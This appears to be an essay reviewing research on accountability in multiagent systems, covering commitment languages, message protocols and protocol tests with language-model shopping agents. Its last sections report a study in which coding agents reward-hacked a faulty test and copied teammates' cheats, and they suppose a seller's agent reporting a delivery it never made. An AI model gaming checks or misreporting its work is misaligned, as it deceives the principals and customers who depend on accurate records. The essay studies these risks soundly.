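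Chopra and Singh argue that penalties and rewards come after accountability and do not define it. In their example, a nurse, Bob, may not give a patient, Charlie, a certain controlled drug without a physician's prescription, but he gives it anyway when Charlie's heart is stopping. Suppose that breaking the rule carries a penalty, such as the loss of Bob's bonus. If the penalty were part of what accountability means, Bob could accept it and owe no explanation. Bob may also know that nobody will punish him for saving a life, and the hospital might even reward him, but he still has to account for giving the drug.

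These arguments damage the work they criticise less than Chopra and Singh suggest. Chopra and Singh say that Haeberlen considers only the tracing of actions. Haeberlen (2009), in *A Case for the Accountable Cloud*, does define an accountable system as one that reliably detects faults and links each to at least one faulty machine. But the proposal also includes an agreement between a provider and a customer that rents its computers. The customer can request an audit for any period. The audit either confirms that the provider kept the agreement or produces evidence of a breach that an arbitrator or judge can check. This is close to Chopra and Singh's idea of one principal answering to another for an expectation, although the proposal lacks a stage at which the provider explains why the breach happened.

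Tracing also has practical value. The hospital owes the patient an explanation whether or not it can identify the leaker, but it may have little to tell the patient without a record of who opened the file. Chopra and Singh accept that tracing is an important aid to accountability.

The argument about punishment has a similar weakness. In *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011) call someone accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever they violate it, there is some chance that they are, or could be, punished. Punishment means that violators end up worse off than if they had obeyed. The definition does not require anyone to carry out the punishment. The police may ignore minor crimes to protect a larger investigation, for example, but the offenders are still accountable because the police could punish them. Likewise, a hospital that rewards Bob could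 have punished him, so he remains accountable under this definition.

*Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, also published in 2011, by Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, describes an emergency much like Bob's. A physician who needs the records of another practice's patient presents a medical ID and a short description of the emergency, and gets temporary access. The system logs the explanation for a later audit, and the prospect of legal and professional consequences deters abuse. Here the physician has to give reasons as well as face a possible penalty.

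Chopra and Singh argue more convincingly that a penalty cannot replace an explanation. Feigenbaum and colleagues discuss a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the policy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Anyone who bids differently does worse on average, and this loss counts as an automatic punishment, although nobody else knows about the violation. This bidder is accountable under the definition but has no one to answer to. Feigenbaum and colleagues themselves ask whether "deterrence" would be a better general term.

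Chopra and Singh also cite Grant and Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) for the view that sanctions are not part of the definition of accountability. But Grant and Keohane define accountability as including the right to impose sanctions on those who fail in their responsibilities. They do agree with Chopra and Singh that both sides must recognise the standards and the account-taker's authority as legitimate.

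The disagreement matters less in practice, because Chopra and Singh allow an organisation to add penalties as separate requirements. In their example, the hospital commits to demoting a charge nurse who fails to mark a clean bed as available. This would give nurses a stronger reason to report beds, but also perhaps to hide them more carefully.

### Giving an account and having it judged

If the hospital discovers a hidden bed, the model entitles it to ask Neurosciences for an explanation but specifies little about what should happen next. This gap is the basis of Cranefield and Oren's main objection in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026). They agree that norms and commitments are important for accountability but call them "insufficient to capture all of the concept's elements". In the description of accountability they adopt from earlier research, the account-giver provides information,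 the two sides debate it, and the account-taker then reaches a judgment. The judgment may lead to a sanction, compensation, correction of the error or steps to prevent a repeat.

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with an imagined earthquake. A robot delivering supplies changes its route to let a rescue robot pass, meets an obstacle not on its map, and arrives hours late. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its norms allow such a request only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour. The robot had broken no norm, and the operator found the fault in the norm only by questioning the robot's explanation.

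The operator also orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpones their maintenance, and several later stop working. A supervisor finds that the operator failed to consult a technician. Judgments can therefore be mistaken, and the people who make them may have to answer for them in turn.

The hospital would need a similar process. Neurosciences might say that it hid the bed because a shift was ending, and somebody would have to decide whether that was a good excuse and whether to discipline the nurses or change the shifts. Cranefield and Oren list further problems, such as deciding which records to keep in case someone asks for an account, and when an inquiry is worthwhile. They offer a research agenda and some initial ideas but no working system.

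Part of Cranefield and Oren's objection concerns who can be accountable. They want software agents to give accounts, demand them and judge them. Chopra and Singh could let an agent do this for a principal, but the principal would still be the one who had to answer. Either way, the gap in the process remains, because people and organisations also need to debate and judge explanations.

An earlier version of this work, *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents* (Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2018), proposed that an accountable agent should understand what others expect of it, answer questions about its past decisions, argue about them, and change its reasoning as a result. If its actions affect people, it should also take human values into account. Chopra and Singh had already agreed in 2021 that these capabilities were useful for agents that respond to accountability requirements.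 They also called for a way for stakeholders to negotiate norms, for instance to remove those that people often have to break for good reason. They did not add debate or judgment to their definition of accountability, which still rests on the account-taker's standing to ask.

Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio have made more use of the accounts themselves. In *The AThOS Project*, they treat accountability as feedback that helps an organisation improve. In one example, a worker prepares a wall with dark filler left over from another job, and the painter can no longer paint it white at the agreed price. It is unclear who is accountable, because the painter never said that the wall had to be white. Baldoni and colleagues would let the painter state this condition before accepting the job, and the organisation would then add it to the other worker's task. In the hospital, Neurosciences could similarly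 make complete lab work a condition of accepting a patient.

In later work, which Cranefield and Oren summarise, Baldoni and colleagues use accounts to recover from failures. An agreement specifies who may request an account from whom, under what condition and in what form. The account is a sequence of events, and if it includes a disturbance, the system starts a recovery strategy. Baldoni and colleagues have implemented this on an existing platform for programming agents. In the hospital, if an account showed that a bed was free but nobody could prepare it before the shift ended, the system might automatically pass the job to the next shift.

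Cranefield and Oren consider this a well-founded way to handle the information stage. But it assumes that the agents are fairly similar, see the task in the same way and need to give only one account. The hospital departments do not see the task in the same way, because Emergency judges a transfer mainly by its speed and Neurosciences by the patient's care. They could agree on every event in a delayed transfer and still disagree about whether the delay was justified.

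## Online purchases: commitments, protocols and AI agents

A buyer and a seller can avoid some disputes like the hospital's by agreeing beforehand what counts as late, precisely enough for software to work out whether someone has broken a promise. In a short example from Chopra's 2022 overview, a seller quotes a price, a buyer accepts and pays, and the seller delivers.

### A promise with deadlines

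Chopra wrote the example in Cupid, a language he and Singh designed for stating commitments so that a computer can check them against a business database. The seller's quote creates a commitment to deliver the item. The commitment becomes active if the buyer accepts and pays at least the quoted price within five days, and the seller then has ten days to deliver. If the seller breaks this commitment, a second one requires it to refund, within two days, at least what the buyer paid.

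Suppose the seller sends the quote on 1 March, the buyer accepts and pays on 4 March, and the seller then does nothing.

| Date | Event | Commitment to deliver | Commitment to refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The seller sends the quote | Created | Created |
| 4 March | The buyer accepts and pays | Active, with delivery due by 14 March | No change |
| 14 March | The delivery deadline passes | Violated | Active, with the refund due by 16 March |
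| 16 March | The refund deadline passes | Violated | Violated |

If the buyer had not paid by 6 March, the commitment to deliver would have expired without being violated. *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) defines deadlines strictly, so if the buyer pays at noon on 4 March, a delivery at noon on 14 March is already late.

The records need identifiers. Suppose a seller promises, for every price and every item, that if the buyer pays the price, the seller will deliver the item. Taken literally, this promise would oblige the seller to deliver every item after a single payment. In Chopra's example, each quote has an identifier that the payment and the delivery repeat, so the software can match the payment to the right delivery. Cupid then generates the database queries, such as one that finds all violated commitments. According to the overview, five lines of Cupid can produce a thousand lines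 of query code.

The example has two gaps. First, nothing further happens if the seller misses the refund deadline on 16 March. Chopra mentions that authorities might revoke the trading credentials of a seller who repeatedly breaks commitments, so a person or organisation eventually has to step in. Second, the buyer has promised nothing, so a buyer who accepts the quote but never pays hasn't broken a commitment. In a 2015 paper, Chopra and Singh show how to add such a promise, with a customer committing to pay within ten days of shipment if the merchant ships within five days of the order.

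### What the seller must know before delivering

The commitments depend on events such as payment and delivery, and the parties' software needs rules for the messages that report these events. Chopra writes the rules in BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language. Earlier protocol languages usually specified the order in which agents may send messages. Singh (2011), in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming*, proposed specifying only the information in each message. The sender must already know any item marked "in", supplies any item marked "out" for the first time by sending the message, and must not yet know any item marked "nil".

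| Message | Sender | Must already know ("in") | Supplies ("out") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | Seller | Nothing | ID, item, price |
| Accept | Buyer | ID, item, price | Address |
| Pay | Buyer | ID, item, price | Amount paid |
| Deliver | Seller | ID, address | Delivery status |
| Refund | Seller | ID, amount paid | Amount refunded, delivery status |

The ID is the key. It identifies one purchase, and every other item can have only one value for each ID. If the seller quotes $20, no valid message about that purchase can give a different price. To change the price, the seller has to make a new quote with a new ID.

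The seller needs the ID and the address to deliver, but not the payment, so it can send the item as soon as it receives the acceptance, even if no payment has arrived. Singh regards the order of payment and delivery as a convention, since customers pay first in a fast-food restaurant and last in a traditional one. A designer who wants payment first can make the payment message supply a token that the seller needs for delivery. Without this requirement, the seller can choose to trust a regular customer and deliver before being paid, but it takes a risk because the buyer in this example has not promised to pay.

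Chopra's purchase example does not use "nil", but a designer could use it to add a cancellation message. If that message marked the delivery status as "nil", the buyer could cancel only before learning of the delivery.

The table also shows a conflict between the protocol and the commitments. Delivery and refund both supply the delivery status, which can have only one value, so the seller can send only one of these messages. If the seller delivers a day late, on 15 March, it has broken its first commitment and owes a refund by 16 March, but the protocol no longer lets it send one. A designer could fix this by giving the refund its own status, but would then have to decide whether a buyer whose parcel is a day late should get both the item and the money. Chopra and Singh have since worked on a language that combines protocols and commitments.

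Software can enforce the protocol by refusing to send an invalid message, such as a second price for the same purchase. It cannot enforce the commitment this way, because a seller can break it by sending nothing. For example, a seller who stays silent until 16 March breaks both promises without violating the protocol.

### Two databases and one promise

The buyer and the seller each work out from their own records whether the seller has kept its commitment, and they can reach different answers because no central computer decides. Suppose the buyer's payment of 4 March takes three days to arrive, and the seller's software dates payments by their arrival. According to the buyer's database, the seller must deliver by 14 March, but according to the seller's, the offer expired on 6 March and the seller owes no delivery. The parties could avoid this by putting the date of payment in the message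 itself, although a dishonest buyer could then backdate it.

A missing message causes a similar problem. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, point out that a seller who has received no payment cannot tell whether the payment is delayed or the buyer never sent it. Network software can resend a lost message, but it cannot help if the buyer never sent one. In their example, the seller's agent sends the buyer a daily reminder until the payment arrives, up to a maximum of five.

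In a separate paper on keeping the two parties' views in agreement, Chopra and Singh (2015) say a shortcoming of their approach in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (2009) was that it needed a network that delivers messages in order. The overview describes the newer solution as an algorithm that each agent runs on its own records.

A blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, could also give both parties the same history. Developers often use blockchains for "smart contracts", programs that carry out the terms of a deal automatically so that nobody can break them. Chopra and Singh reject these as a substitute for real contracts. In the overview, Chopra argues that the possibility of violation is central to a contract, and that trying to replace social relationships with a program is a mistake. He and Singh would store the events on the blockchain and have a program report whether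 each commitment is active, fulfilled or violated. The parties would decide what to do about a violation.

In the purchase, a smart contract could hold the buyer's money and return it on 14 March if it had no record of a delivery. It would do so even if the buyer had asked the seller to deliver a week later, unless the programmer had foreseen such requests. Chopra and Singh's version handles this better, because the buyer can accept the seller's explanation. But for a small purchase from an unknown seller, many buyers would reasonably prefer the automatic refund to the right to demand an explanation.

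### Letting a language model do the shopping

So far, the buyer and seller could have used ordinary programs that follow fixed rules. Companies now build agents around large language models, which can decide what to buy and how to reply. In August 2025 Chopra presented *Agentic AI Needs Interaction-Oriented Programming*, a talk on such agents co-authored with Singh, to a web community group. He called language models unreliable, but noted that their actions may "create, discharge, or violate commitments" between people and organisations. If a seller's agent quotes $2 for an item worth $200, the seller has promised to sell it for $2.

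Chopra also objected to the usual way of combining agents, in which one program assigns tasks to all of them. A company can organise its own agents this way, but a buyer would not let the seller's program direct the buyer's agent. He proposed giving the agents a shared protocol and leaving each principal to decide how its own agent uses it. His example, a purchase that also involves a bank, allows 658 sequences of events, and nobody has to program them one by one.

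Four months before the talk, Google had launched Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for connecting different companies' agents. Joshi, Singh and Chopra (2026) criticise A2A in *Ahoy* for offering only one communicative act, delegating a task. They argue that this does not suit agents that represent independent parties, because a buyer cannot simply assign work to a seller. In BSPL, by contrast, quoting, accepting and rejecting are separate acts, and a designer can add any others an application needs.

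In *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) mainly wanted agents from different vendors to find one another, exchange information securely and coordinate their work. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do, and another agent sends it a task and tracks the task's progress. The agents can also exchange free-form messages, so a seller's agent could send a quote or refuse an order. The criticism is therefore too strong if it is about what agents can communicate over A2A. It is fairer if it is about meaning, because a task status such as "completed" or "failed" does not specify what the seller owes the buyer or by when.

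Many companies have found A2A useful anyway. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organisations grew from about 50 to more than 150 in a year, and that companies were using the protocol in supply chains, finance and insurance. Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant with agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). On one of his last slides in 2025, Chopra wrote that his side had plenty of running code but still needed "rough consensus".

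The Linux Foundation also describes a payments extension that can record cryptographic evidence of a user's consent to a purchase. This would help with accountability, because buyers could not easily disown an order that their agent had placed. But the seller's promise to deliver needs a record as well.

### Two tests of the protocols

Joshi and colleagues built Ahoy to test whether a language model could follow BSPL protocols without being programmed for each one. A user chooses a role, such as buyer, and describes a goal in ordinary language. A program called an adapter then works out which messages the protocol currently allows. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picks one and fills in the missing information, and the adapter checks the message before sending it.

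In the first test, the agent asked for quotes for a pen, received offers of $5 and $4, and took the cheaper one. With no change to its code, it then played a merchant in a logistics protocol, arranging labels and wrapping for orders. In a longer run, it played both roles at once. It bought a glass vase, a ceramic plate and a wooden bat, and arranged their labelling and packing, in 20 messages over 70 seconds. It did not mix up information from the two protocols.

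The researchers also gave the agent a choice between express and standard delivery. It chose express for a user who wanted a pen as soon as possible, and standard for one who wanted the cheapest option. In another test, they interrupted the purchase of a pen with a request for a trolley, and the agent bought both, each within its own budget.

No message in any of these runs violated the protocol. The adapter would have blocked an invalid message, but the model never proposed one. This is encouraging for a small model that had only a short explanation of BSPL in its instructions. But the adapter had already narrowed the model's choices to valid messages, and the researchers wrote the few scenarios themselves. They limit their claim to these scenarios and leave comparisons with other systems and tests of other models to future work. The runs don't show how often the same model would have made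 mistakes if it had read the protocol and written its own messages without that help.

*Strabo*, by Christie, Singh and Chopra, tests a related method on the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard, published in January 2026, for online shopping by AI agents. The standard's designers describe it in prose, data formats and examples. Christie and colleagues formally modeled its checkout in Langshaw, a newer protocol language from the same group. Langshaw also specifies who has authority over each piece of information.

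The standard works only if the buyer's agent waits for a reply after every step, a requirement that Christie and colleagues found to be implicit when they wrote the model. If the agent corrects the address, for example, and then completes the checkout without waiting, the merchant may process the completion first and send the order to the old address. In their simplest model, nobody can change a checkout after creating it. A buyer who wants a different address cancels the checkout and starts another, so it is always clear which version the buyer has agreed to. The drawback is that an observer cannot tell a correction from a real cancellation.

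Christie and colleagues then connected their own buyer's agent to Google's sample merchant through a program that translated between the two protocols, and the agent completed its checkouts. This shows that one company could adopt their method without waiting for others. They describe the test as a demonstration of feasibility. It left out payment and digital wallet providers, and it used a shared server to track the purchase, although much of Chopra's work is about doing without one. The buyer's agent was an ordinary program with sample data, so the test did not show how a language model would behave.

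### Valid messages and broken promises

Neither test measured whether anyone kept a commitment. *Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) explains that BSPL and Langshaw leave norms to a separate layer, and neither Ahoy nor Strabo included that layer. An agent could have quoted a price for an out-of-stock item, taken the buyer's money and never delivered, and the researchers would still have counted no violations.

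Joshi and colleagues suggest that future agents could use commitments to decide when to consult their users. An agent should ask its user before making a new commitment, but not before carrying out one the user has already made. The seller's agent would therefore ask before sending the quote on 1 March and then deliver without asking again. This sensibly limits interruptions, but it does not cover an agent that is about to miss the deadline on 14 March. The seller will have to answer for the breach, so the agent should consult the seller in that case too.

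Adding Cupid would let the buyer's software detect a missed deadline, but only if the records are true. In Chopra's example, the seller sends the message reporting delivery. A seller's agent that has learned to satisfy the software could send this message without sending the parcel, and both databases would then show that the seller had kept its promise. The purchase protocol in Ahoy is safer in this respect because a separate shipper reports the delivery.

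Agents sometimes satisfy an automatic check instead of doing the work, and they can learn this from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They were instructed not to write code aimed at passing a particular test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

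Rejecting cheats gave only limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In another, Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, and the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. The model also mattered, as Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

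Vaid did not test Chopra's method. Vaid's agents worked on code in teams, without commitments or information protocols, and did not represent separate principals who could demand explanations from one another. Sellers' agents in a real market might also see much less of one another's conduct. Still, the agents broke an explicit rule after seeing others get away with cheating, so writing down a norm and recording its violations may not be enough to make agents follow it. A seller that has to answer for its agent would at least have a reason to choose a model that reports problems, and to keep examples of successful cheating out of the records the model reads.

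Vaid recommends that a system accept only work that has passed tests the agents cannot see. In the purchase, the equivalent would be to count a delivery only when the shipper or the buyer confirms it. A dishonest buyer could then deny receiving the parcel to get a refund, and someone would have to hear both sides.
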